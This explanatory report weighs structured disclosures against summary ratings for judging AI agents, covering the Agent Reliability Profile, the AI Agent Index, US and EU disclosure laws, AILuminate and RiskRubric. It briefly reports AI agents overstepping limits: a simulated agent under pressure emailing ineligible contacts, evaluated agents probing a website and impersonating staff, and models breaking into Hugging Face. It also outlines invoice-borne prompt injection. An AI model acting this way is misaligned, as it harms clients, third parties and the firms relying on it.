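# Structured Disclosures or Summary Ratings for Reporting the Trustworthiness of AI Agents

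## AI agents, the people who rely on them, and what they are told

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions through tools, such as sending messages, changing files or making payments. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes two pieces of ordinary software that surround the model. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services, and the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The model then uses those results to plan its next step, and the loop repeats. An agent can therefore do damage directly, whereas bad advice from a chatbot without this loop does damage only if a person acts on it.

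Most people and firms that use AI agents, or deal with them, cannot test the agents and have to rely on what someone tells them. This information can be a structured disclosure, a report with fixed fields that leaves the overall judgement to the reader, or a summary rating, a single verdict such as a grade or a trust score. Bond investors, food shoppers and families choosing a nursing home have had both forms for decades, but the choice between them is still open for AI agents.

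### The same agent, set up twice

A firm could set up an agent to handle its bills in two ways, using the same version of the same model. In the first, the agent has read-only access to the invoices in a mailbox and the bank statement, and every Friday it lists what is due. In the second, it can also send payments from the account. If the agent misreads one invoice in a thousand and the firm receives two thousand a month, the read-only set-up gives the bookkeeper two wrong lines in a list each month, with a decent chance of spotting them. With the payment permission, the same errors become two wrong payments, and the firm may not get the money back. The permission also makes a "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in the text of an invoice, more harmful, because the attacker could redirect money instead of only spoiling a list.

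Test results for the model alone therefore leave out much of the risk. The risk depends on the deployment, meaning one agent as set up with a particular model version, tools, permissions, controls and owner. For this reason, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the deployment as the unit for its proposed standard record of agents at financial firms. It also proposes recording the date of the configuration, since a model update or a new tool can raise the risk without anyone at the firm having decided to take more of it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes much the same argument about agents that operate a computer, though without measurements.

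Permissions change how much harm an error can do, and the set-up can also change how often the agent makes one. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager with 415 contact records and had an agent send quarterly performance updates, which only 14 of the contacts were eligible to receive. A simulated manager then sent six increasingly impatient messages about the low number reached, none of which gave permission to go further. When the agent's instructions named the three conditions a recipient had to meet, it emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. With the same model, data and pressure, but instructions stating only that it "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting", it did so in 13 of 15 runs, and in the worst run 220 people got an email. The firm's records also affected which rules the agent relaxed. With one version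 of the database it relaxed the rule on investor status but kept the rule on consent, and with another it relaxed the consent rule in all 15 runs.

This is a simulation by a single author who has a commercial interest in AI governance advice, and nearly all the runs used one model. Voroshilov offers it as proof that the failure can happen, and the rates should not be applied to other firms. But showing that it can happen is enough here, because a buyer who knew everything about the model in that experiment but nothing about the instructions could not have told the safer deployment from the dangerous one.

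### Who relies on an agent

A relying party is anyone who is at risk if the agent misbehaves and must decide whether to use or deal with it. The bill agent has at least six kinds of relying party.

A consumer who wants an AI agent to pay the household bills will probably choose one in a few minutes, on a phone, with no technical training and with the rent money at stake. They must decide whether to install it and how much to let it do. *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that, of 2,065 US consumers, 72% had used an AI assistant and 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. When the question named Visa as the manager of such payments, 61% said they would trust it. Visa published the survey and has an interest in that answer, but the result suggests that many people rely on a familiar name when they know little about the system. Consumers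 have more to worry about than mistaken payments. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may favour sales or engagement over the user's interest, according to *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, a summary by the law firm Bristows.

A company buying the agent has more time, perhaps weeks, and can negotiate a contract. It must decide whether to buy the agent and which permissions to switch on. It also takes on liability to its customers. SCL's *CMA issues guidance on agentic AI and consumer law* explains that under UK consumer law a business is responsible for its agent even if a third party designed or supplied it. Companies differ a good deal in expertise. A large bank has a risk department, whereas the firm in Voroshilov's simulation, modelled on the typical Hong Kong boutique, has 38 staff, a compliance consultant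 two days a month and nobody in charge of security.

The operators of online shops and suppliers' payment pages don't choose the agents that visit, but they have to admit each one or turn it away, often within seconds. Retailers' policies differ widely. In October 2026, the shopping channel QVC let agents complete purchases, the fashion group Tapestry sold through Google's AI tools but kept agents off its own checkout, and Amazon blocked outside agents while building its own, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Sites that sell nothing can be exposed too. The same month, agents in a safety evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

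Insurers and regulators look at many deployments at once. An insurer asked to cover the firm against wrong payments must set a price, so it needs facts that bear on the size and frequency of losses, such as the largest sum the agent can send without approval. Its specialists can work with such facts if they come in comparable form. A bank regulator must decide which firms to examine first. Hsu and colleagues point out that regulators lack a shared vocabulary for agent risk, which makes it hard to compare deployments or spot unusual ones. In the United States, April 2026 guidance from the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI outside the rules on model risk.

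The last kind of relying party is another agent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the example of a planning agent that assembles a contract review. It delegates the summary of the indemnification clauses to an agent listed in a public registry under exactly that skill, then copies the result into the final document. The bill agent might similarly ask an outside agent to check a supplier's bank details. Software can read any number of fields quickly, but it cannot establish that a claim is true just by reading it.

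People with more at stake do not always have more time or skill. Consumers have the least of both, and may have the most to lose relative to what they own.

### What the insiders know

Even with unlimited time, relying parties would have a problem, because the developer and deployer hold the facts. The developer has the test results and the record of past failures. The deployer knows which permissions are on and whether the advertised approval step is actually running. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) calls the outsider's position "capability opacity", the lack of a structured, reviewable account of what an agent can access, remember, change, delegate and later prove. Developers and deployers also gain from making an agent look safe. A reassuring account of the bill agent helps to win the customer, persuades the shop to accept the agent and may lower the insurance premium.

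George Akerlof's "market for lemons" (1970), named after slang for bad used cars, is a standard economic model of this situation. Suppose half the bill agents on sale are worth £100 a year to a buyer and the other half are worth only £20 because they sometimes lose money. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay about £60, the average. Developers whose good agents cost more than that to provide will leave the market, which lowers the share of good agents and therefore the price buyers will pay. More developers of good agents then leave, and this repeats until mostly lemons remain.

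A well-known reply is that if sellers can prove quality at no cost, the best seller will do so, then the next best, to avoid being mistaken for one of the rest, and so on until only the worst keep quiet. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews why this process usually stops short: sellers disclose selectively, delay bad news, or bury it under complexity. In the paper's experiment, participants could hand over decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, to an AI system chosen from a pool of ten, some of them poor. With no information about quality, people used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing them only each system's accuracy improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. However, those accuracy figures were honest, and the systems only made predictions. The experiment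 gives good reason to think that true information helps people choose, even when it is incomplete, but leaves open what happens when sellers report on their own systems.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, first released February 2026) provides the fullest public measurement of the gap for agents. The team used language models to search for candidate products, found 95 and kept 30. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue goals over several steps, change things in its environment and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable off the shelf for general purposes, and significant, for example because it had heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Of the 30 products, 12 are chat applications, 5 work through a browser and 13 are platforms for business tasks.

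Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all. Each researcher handled the same fields for every product, which helps keep the entries consistent, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They used only public documents and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. About 23% replied, and only 4 of 30 gave substantive comments.

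Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for people who report bugs, and known incidents. Across the 30 products, the team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%. The share across all 1,350 entries was about 17%. Business platforms had the highest share, at 66%, and a firm's bill agent would most likely run on one of those. The developers of 25 products had published no internal safety results, and the team found nothing on third-party testing for 23.

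Only four products, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, had their own system card, a document in which the developer reports safety tests of the agent itself. For other agents, readers can at best consult the underlying model's card, which would be identical for the agent that only reads bills and the one that pays them. Staufer and colleagues see this pattern as a weak form of "safety washing", in which developers publicize general commitments to safety but selectively release the evidence needed to judge the risk.

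The number 135 needs some care because an empty entry means that the researchers found nothing public. The developer may have run the tests and kept the results private, or may show them to large customers under a confidentiality agreement. The count also gives a missing bug-reward scheme the same weight as a missing safety evaluation. It covers well-known general-purpose products, not specialised agents or those that firms build for their own use. The overall number of empty fields rose from 198 in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* in February to 227 in the version for a conference in June. The Index describes the products as they stood on 31 December 2025, and no newer edition had appeared by early December 2026.

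Even a complete set of entries would describe a product and not a particular deployment of it. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, the researchers recorded the most capable version that a customer could readily configure. Only the firm using such a platform can report whether it has switched on payments. One of their case studies, of the business software company HubSpot, shows that even insiders each have only part of the relevant information. The platform cannot foresee every use customers will make of its agents, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model.

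### The question of form

Disclosures and ratings can report the same evidence, so the comparison is about which form each reader should receive. Suppose a tester gives the bill-paying agent 1,000 invoices, with a cap of £500 on any one payment. The agent pays 997 correctly and sends three payments to the wrong account. A structured disclosure would give the number of invoices, the three errors, the cap, the tester's name and the date. A summary rating from the same test would give only a grade, such as a B.

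The choice between a disclosure and a rating is separate from whether the log is true and whether the firm must publish. If the tester made up the log, the disclosure and the B grade both mislead. If the firm withholds the log, readers get neither, and the 135 empty entries in the Index are mostly evidence about that problem. Mixing these questions makes comparisons unreliable. For example, an audited disclosure may well do better than a grade from a rater whom the rated firm pays, but the audit could be the whole reason.

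The separation is not perfect, since the form can affect how easily a firm gets away with leaving something out. Staufer and colleagues could count the gaps only because they had fixed the fields beforehand, whereas a grade can be worked out from whatever evidence is available, without showing the reader that anything is missing. The comparison of forms includes this kind of effect but excludes outright forgery of the test log.

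## What a structured disclosure is

A structured disclosure is a report that has the same fields for every agent, uses shared definitions, and lists facts separately instead of combining them into a judgement. Fixed fields make gaps visible, as they did in the AI Agent Index. If nobody has tested how the bill-paying agent handles a forged invoice, the field for that test is empty, and a customer can ask why.

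Shared definitions matter because the same figure can describe very different agents. Suppose two developers each report an error rate of 0.3%, but the first counts every payment sent to a wrong account and the second counts only those the customer never got back. The second agent may send ten times as many payments to wrong accounts. Reporting each fact separately also lets readers use only the ones they need, so an insurer can look at the payment cap and the error rate and ignore the list of supported languages.

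A free-form safety report can contain better evidence than any structured disclosure, but the developer chooses what it covers. If a test is missing from the report, an outsider can't easily tell whether it went badly or nobody ran it. A marketing claim such as "bank-grade security" is even less informative, because no test result would show it to be false.

Certificates are easier to confuse with disclosures, because they usually rest on an audit. For example, accredited auditors check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Hsu and colleagues point out that the certificate covers the company's management system, not the behaviour of any particular agent. Even a certificate for a single agent would be closer to a summary rating, because the customer would learn that the agent passed but would not see the results.

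### From model cards to agents

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that give a model's intended use, test conditions, performance and limitations. Around the same time, a group at IBM proposed FactSheets for AI services, based on the declarations that suppliers of other goods use to state that a product meets a standard. System cards then extended the practice from the model to the whole product around it.

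System cards no longer follow a fixed form. Those from leading developers can run to more than a hundred pages, and each company chooses its own headings and tests. They contain a lot of evidence but are slow to compare. The AI Agent Index found that most agents don't have one.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

The Agent Reliability Profile is an attempt to bring back the fixed form and apply it to deployments. Hsu and colleagues circulated it for comment in September 2026 as a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium known for its AI benchmarks. They wrote it for financial firms and think other industries could adapt it.

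They argue that nobody can answer "Is this agent reliable?" without knowing how much the agent does alone, where it works, what it may do and what contains it. Each Profile therefore makes a narrower claim, that one deployment works reliably within stated limits. For a deployment D, those limits form the scope:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

**T is the autonomy tier.** At T0 the agent can only read and suggest. At T1 a person starts each action. At T2 the agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every action that matters. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when it meets a listed hazard. At T4 nobody approves actions as they happen, and software blocks any outside the limits. If nobody has specified these details, the deployment is marked U, for "unprofiled".

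The tier depends on what people do as well as on the settings. A firm might require its bookkeeper to approve every payment, but if the log shows that the bookkeeper approves each one within two seconds, the agent belongs at T3 rather than T2.

**O is the operating domain**, which covers the use case, data, customers, country and consequences of failure. The idea comes from self-driving cars, which may be safe on a motorway in daylight but unsafe on an icy lane. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases in finance. It also proposes testing whether an agent can notice that a request falls outside its domain and stop.

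**A⁺ lists the permitted actions and A⁻ lists the prohibited ones.** The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, roughly by how hard they are to undo. Reading data is A1, drafting something for a person is A3, contacting someone outside the firm is A7, moving funds is A9, and creating other agents or giving them credentials is A12. Because the disclosure includes both lists, a customer does not have to assume that the agent cannot move money just because A⁺ leaves it out.

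**C is the set of controls around the agent**, such as payment caps, approval steps, read-only access and the ability to reverse changes. The draft lists 55 controls.

The two set-ups of the bill agent use the same model but would have very different scopes. The read-only version is at T0 and has A9 on its prohibited list. The paying version has A9 on its permitted list and the £500 cap among its controls, and it is at T4 if nobody approves its payments.

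The scope only states the limits. The issued Profile adds the reasons to believe that they hold:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E stands for the evidence, F for the floors, and V for the conditions under which the Profile stays valid. I contains the signatures and identifies the issuer, deployment, test method and version of the form.

The evidence includes the source of every important field, which can be a measurement, a check of the agent's actual settings, a signed company document or the word of a named owner. A field can also be marked absent. When sources disagree, the Profile has to show the conflict. For example, company policy might give the agent read-only access while its login can also change records.

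A floor is a minimum result that good results elsewhere cannot offset. If the bill agent fails to meet a floor for avoiding payments to unapproved accounts, the firm cannot issue a Profile, even if the agent handled 99.9% of invoices correctly.

The validity conditions set an expiry date and list the changes that void the Profile earlier. These include a new operating domain, a more consequential class of action, the removal of an important control, and a change to the model or surrounding software that could alter the behaviour tested. For example, allowing the read-only bill agent to make payments would void its Profile the same day.

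#### Assurance levels and the benchmark flag

The Profile's fields stay the same however strong the evidence is, and a separate assurance level describes that strength. At Level 1, the firm compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the firm tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests in that environment. Levels can differ between parts of the scope, and the headline level is the lowest of them.

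Two firms' results are not comparable at any assurance level, because each firm tests on its own data and systems. The draft therefore has a separate benchmark flag, which shows that an independent assessor has run the agent in a shared test environment with hidden, rotating scenarios. The flag does not raise the assurance level, because an agent can do well in the shared environment and still fail in the bank's own systems.

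Compiling a Profile by hand for every agent would be impractical at some firms. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. The draft proposes a Profile for the platform in such cases, which sets an upper limit on what any agent built there can do. Each agent still has its own ordinary Profile, which refers to the platform's. At Level 1, the firm can generate the agent's Profile largely automatically, because the platform already records each agent's settings. But if the claim about the platform turns out to be false, every Profile that depends on it is void.

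### A filled-in Profile

Banks use software to flag transactions that might be money laundering, and staff then sort the real cases from the false alarms. One of the draft's two worked examples is an agent that helps with this sorting. In the table below, the scope, floors and validity period come from the draft. The results, provenance and assurance level are invented to show how a complete entry might look.

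| Field | Entry | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier (T) | T2: an analyst approves every decision on an alert | Measured from approval logs |
| Operating domain (O) | Alerts on retail customers for two patterns: splitting up deposits to avoid reporting limits, and moving funds on rapidly | Signed company document |
| Permitted actions (A⁺) | Read case data, analyse it, draft a narrative, recommend a decision | Checked against settings |
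| Prohibited actions (A⁻) | Close a case, report to the authorities, freeze an account, contact a customer or third party | Checked against settings |
| Controls (C) | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence | Checked against settings |
| Floors (F) | No invented facts in a narrative: passed. No attempt to decide a case, report it or contact a customer: passed | Measured |
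| Results (part of E) | Of 1,500 test alerts, 1,410 recommendations matched those of senior analysts, 60 escalated harmless activity and 30 dismissed suspicious activity | Measured |
| Behaviour when the customer database fails | No entry | Absent |
| Validity (V) | One month, or until a material change to the model, tools, controls or types of alert | Signed by owner |
| Assurance level | Level 2: tested by the bank | Signed by owner |

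A bank examiner can learn from this disclosure that the agent cannot close a case by itself. The evidence is a check of the agent's settings, not just a policy. The examiner can also see that the agent wrongly dismissed 30 suspicious alerts and that nobody has tested what it does when the database fails.

The examiner can also work out how much the clean result on invented facts shows. If the agent invented a fact in one narrative out of every 500, it would still have about a 5% chance of inventing none in 1,500 test alerts. At a bank with 10,000 alerts a month, that rate would produce about 20 narratives with an invented fact. The test therefore rules out a high rate, but the true rate could still be high enough to cause problems. The examiner could not have worked this out without knowing how many alerts were tested.

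The examiner can't conclude anything from the Profile about terrorist financing, sanctions evasion or customers in another country, because the draft's example puts them out of scope. The examiner also can't conclude that this agent is better than another bank's, because there is no benchmark flag. And since the bank ran the tests itself, the examiner has to rely on the bank's claim that the 1,500 alerts were a fair sample.

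### Why the Profile has no overall score

In their draft, Hsu and colleagues ask for separate figures on task success, consistency between similar inputs, rule-following, attempts at prohibited actions, recovery from failure and several other things. Their main reason for not combining these figures is that a good average can hide a critical failure. They also want no statement in a Profile to go beyond its evidence. Grades encourage readers to compare agents, so they allow comparative grades only with the benchmark flag, where the agents have faced the same test.

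These are good reasons to distrust a careless score, but they do not show that every score is misleading. Floors already stop an average from hiding a critical failure, and a rater could apply them before giving a grade. The draft also has no evidence that people make better decisions with separate figures.

The draft acknowledges that much remains untested. Its first milestone is for two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same words. Any comparison of Profiles depends on shared definitions, which remain an aim until that milestone is reached. The draft also acknowledges that firms will be tempted to classify their agents favourably, and that the first two levels rely on self-assessment. Level 3 is meant to help, but the draft leaves open who would qualify as an independent assessor and how to handle conflicts of interest.

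The Profile has other limits. A test environment is simpler than real operations, and an agent can change between tests. Some firms with old computer systems may be unable to list every tool their agents can reach. The Profile also leaves fairness, consumer compliance and the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks. Its ranking of actions ignores data theft through security flaws, so reading data looks like the safest class of action. That might not be true for a household that gives an agent access to its bank statements.

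### What the law requires

Nobody has to publish an Agent Reliability Profile. Existing AI disclosure duties mostly concern models and the companies that develop them, as the table shows for early December 2026.

| Law | Status | What the duty attaches to | What the public can read | What only others can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large models and their developers | Transparency reports and risk frameworks | State officials: incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use |
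| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large models and their developers | Much the same, plus a list of registered developers | State officials: much the same |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Models and their providers | A summary of training data | Regulators and companies building on the model: technical documentation |
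| EU AI Act, transparency rules | In force since 2 August 2026, with a short grace period for marking content from older systems | AI systems in use | A notice that they are dealing with AI, and labels on some content | – |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | AI systems for sensitive uses | Registration details for many systems | Regulators and deployers: technical documents and instructions |

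California's law took effect in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before or when releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report with seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their own risk framework.

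The law gives the reports fixed fields but hardly any shared definitions of the results. Two developers can run different tests, summarise them differently and both comply, because a system card containing the required items is enough. The law defines catastrophic risk as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The bill agent could empty a firm's account and still fall far below that threshold.

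The threshold on computing power also leaves out some leading models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more. The law does not require a transparency report for a model below the threshold, however many agents run on it.

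California reserves some information for officials. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while empowering government bodies to verify it. These reports may help the government respond to a catastrophe, but a shop deciding whether to admit an agent cannot read them.

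New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same 10²⁶ threshold and the same seven items as California's law, but a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration for large developers has opened. They must file a "disclosure statement", but it covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not safety, so buyers can't infer from a developer's place on the state's public list that its agents are safe.

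The EU AI Act has a wider reach. It requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the training data. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

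The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. It comes close to a structured disclosure because it includes a standard documentation form that marks each item as meant for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. However, the form describes the model rather than the agent, and the code encourages providers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it. Under the code, providers of the most capable models also send the AI Office a safety and security report, and they need to publish a summary only if the risks call for one.

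A regulator with a right to documents may still not be the first to hear about problems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes how two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

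The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closer to what a relying party needs, because they apply to a system with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants. They require that the organisation using the system be given information about it, and that the system be assessed again after a "substantial modification". The EU has postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Even then, they probably would not cover a bill-paying agent.

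Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, points out that the Act has a rule for when an updated system needs a new assessment, but no test of its own for when two set-ups existing at the same time count as the same system. Without one, it is unclear when evidence about one deployment applies to another. Ferrario recommends standard, auditable reports that allow comparison between deployments, which is roughly what the Agent Reliability Profile is meant to provide.

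For now, these laws do not require a firm to tell its customers or suppliers which actions its agent may take, what controls apply to it or how it performed in tests.

### The case for disclosure

The argument for giving relying parties the facts, and leaving the judgement to them, has three premises:

1. The same failure costs different relying parties different things.
2. Each relying party knows its own possible losses better than a rater does.
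3. People can check and dispute separate facts one at a time.

If these claims are true, relying parties should get the facts rather than a single verdict, which leaves out information they need and makes mistakes harder to find.

The first premise is hard to dispute. In the money-laundering example, a regulator would worry most about the 30 suspicious alerts that the agent dismissed. A customer would worry more about the 60 harmless ones that it escalated, since a bank might freeze the account while it investigates. Neither can learn how often the agent makes the error they care about from the overall figure of 94% agreement with senior analysts, because it combines both kinds of error.

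The second premise is true of some losses and less true of others. A restaurant owner knows, as no rater would, that one late payment to the fish supplier means no fish on Friday. But the owner may have no idea how often banks recover misdirected payments or whether three errors in 1,000 invoices is unusually bad, and a specialist would know more about both. So the premise supports letting people decide how much each kind of harm matters to them, but gives less support for leaving them to estimate the probabilities without help.

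The third premise seems to me the strongest reason to publish the facts even when a rating exists. If a Profile states that an agent cannot move funds and a customer finds a payment in the log, the statement is false. If the agent has a B grade instead, the firm can respond that the rater took many things into account. Specific statements also make the law easier to enforce. California's law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor could more easily prove that a company misreported a test than that its general assurances were too optimistic.

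Disputing a fact requires some access to the evidence, though. A customer can notice a wrong payment, but only the firm and its assessors can see whether the bookkeeper reads each invoice before approving it. The argument also depends on relying parties reading the facts, and a consumer installing a bill-paying app may not read them.

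## What a summary rating is and how it is calculated

A consumer who would never read a disclosure might still look at a grade. A summary rating is one verdict on an ordered scale that stands for many pieces of evidence. A rule connects the evidence to the verdict:

R = g(f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ))

The x's are the separate measures after the rater has put them on a common scale. The aggregation function f combines them into one number, and g converts that number into a grade if the rater uses grades.

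Each step involves a choice. The bill-paying agent paid 997 of 1,000 test invoices correctly, and one rater might enter that as 99.7 out of 100. Another might decide that no firm would accept an accuracy below 99.5% and set 99.5% as 0 and perfection as 100, which turns the same result into 40. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only the final grade can't tell which scale the rater used. The reader also can't work back from the grade to the three wrong payments, because many different sets of results lead to the same grade.

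### Kinds of rating

A numerical score preserves small differences between agents, including those that are only noise. Grades and stars hide most of these differences but exaggerate any that cross a boundary. If a B covers scores from 80 to 90, agents scoring 79.9 and 80.1 get different grades, while agents scoring 80.1 and 89.9 get the same one.

A pass-or-fail rating has only one boundary. *AI Agent Trust Scores*, a survey by RNWY, a company that produces such scores, describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a check of this kind, in which an agent either proves its identity to a shop or doesn't. The check is useful to the shop, but an agent with a proven identity can still pay the wrong supplier.

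Scales can also be absolute or relative. On an absolute scale, the rater fixes the boundary between grades in advance, for example at one wrong payment per 1,000. On a relative scale, the boundary depends on how other agents perform. The best of a group of dangerous agents can then earn a top grade, and an agent can lose its grade because other agents improved.

Ratings with similar names can measure different things. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* rates how agents behave in tests. For one benchmark, Princeton's *Agent* page on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability, 0.95 for robustness and 1.00 for safety, with an overall reliability of 0.79. The overall figure matches the average of the first three scores, and including safety would raise that average to 0.84. There may be good reasons to keep safety separate, but a buyer could easily assume that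 a "reliability" score covers it. The tracker also reports that incorrect charges and refunds are still the most common violation, and that even rare severe failures can rule out using an agent.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, rates companies rather than individual agents. For the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, published in December 2025, outside experts used 35 indicators to grade eight companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. Such a grade may help someone decide which developer to trust in general, but not which agent or set-up to trust.

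Other ratings, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measure openness by giving AI developers points for what they disclose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers this index under transparency, separately from safety benchmarks. The separation makes sense because openness may be indirect evidence of good behaviour but does not measure it. For example, a developer who published a test in which an agent sent one payment in ten to the wrong account would deserve a high mark for openness.

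### AILuminate

MLCommons, the consortium behind the draft Agent Reliability Profile, also runs AILuminate, a benchmark that, unlike the profile, produces a grade. It tests how chatbots respond to prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers. The prompts cover 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and specialised advice. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, 1,000 per category, according to MLCommons.

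Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain how the answers become a grade. Several AI models classify each answer as violating or not, and people check a small sample. The chatbot's score S is the percentage of its answers that violate the standard. MLCommons then divides this by the score of a reference system:

S* = S / S(reference)

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-performing systems among those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and using the worse of their two scores. The last column below shows what the thresholds would mean for a hypothetical reference that gave 120 violating answers out of 12,000.

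| Grade | Threshold | Violating answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | 0–12 |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | 13–60 |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 61–179 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 180–359 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 360 or more |

Only Excellent has a fixed threshold. In this example, a chatbot with 150 violating answers would be Good. If better small models later lowered the reference to 60, the same chatbot would have an S* of 2.5 and drop to Fair without having changed. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, raising the standard. That makes sense for developers, but a buyer has to know when the grade was current. MLCommons therefore requires anyone who quotes a grade to give the benchmark version and the date they looked it up.

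The overall grade pools all 12 categories, so it can hide a poor result in one of them. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 violating answers about self-harm and none about anything else. Its overall S* is 0.83, which is graded Good. If the reference gave only 10 violating answers about self-harm, the chatbot's S* for that category is 10, which is graded Poor. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each category, so readers can find such problems there.

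The grades are also less precise than they look. Ghosh and colleagues designed the classifier to miss as few violations as possible, so it flags many harmless answers. The reference system's score has the same bias, which reduces the effect on the ratio, but the margin of error can still span several grades.

MLCommons chose a single top-level grade for people without technical training who face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a system. Peter Mattson of MLCommons said the aim was grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand", according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). Simple grades still need definitions. The MLCommons website describes Good as a "competitive" level of safety in one answer and as the "minimum acceptable" level in another, and a cautious buyer might accept a system on the first description but keep looking on the second.

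MLCommons keeps the prompts and classifier for its official test secret to prevent developers from training their chatbots to pass. As a result, developers who dispute a grade can't see which answers failed. They can see individual results in a public practice test, but a summary rating still gives outsiders much less to check than a structured disclosure does.

AILuminate is in regular use. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been benchmarked, with safety tests in English, French and Chinese. But the safety grade covers only single exchanges of one prompt and one answer, with no tools or actions. The bill agent's model could get an Excellent for refusing to help with crimes even if the agent paid the wrong supplier. A chatbot that refused every request could also get an Excellent, since the test doesn't measure usefulness.

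MLCommons is developing a separate standard for agents and has proposed a set of ordered maturity levels in a first version released for comment (MLCommons, 2025). An agent at R0, "Research Grade", may be capable of its task, but to reach R1, "Capable", it must be correct in usual circumstances.

### RiskRubric

The first version of RiskRubric, launched in September 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit cybersecurity organisation, gave AI models a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) describes a second version, designed to extend these ratings to agents and to MCP servers, which connect agents to tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

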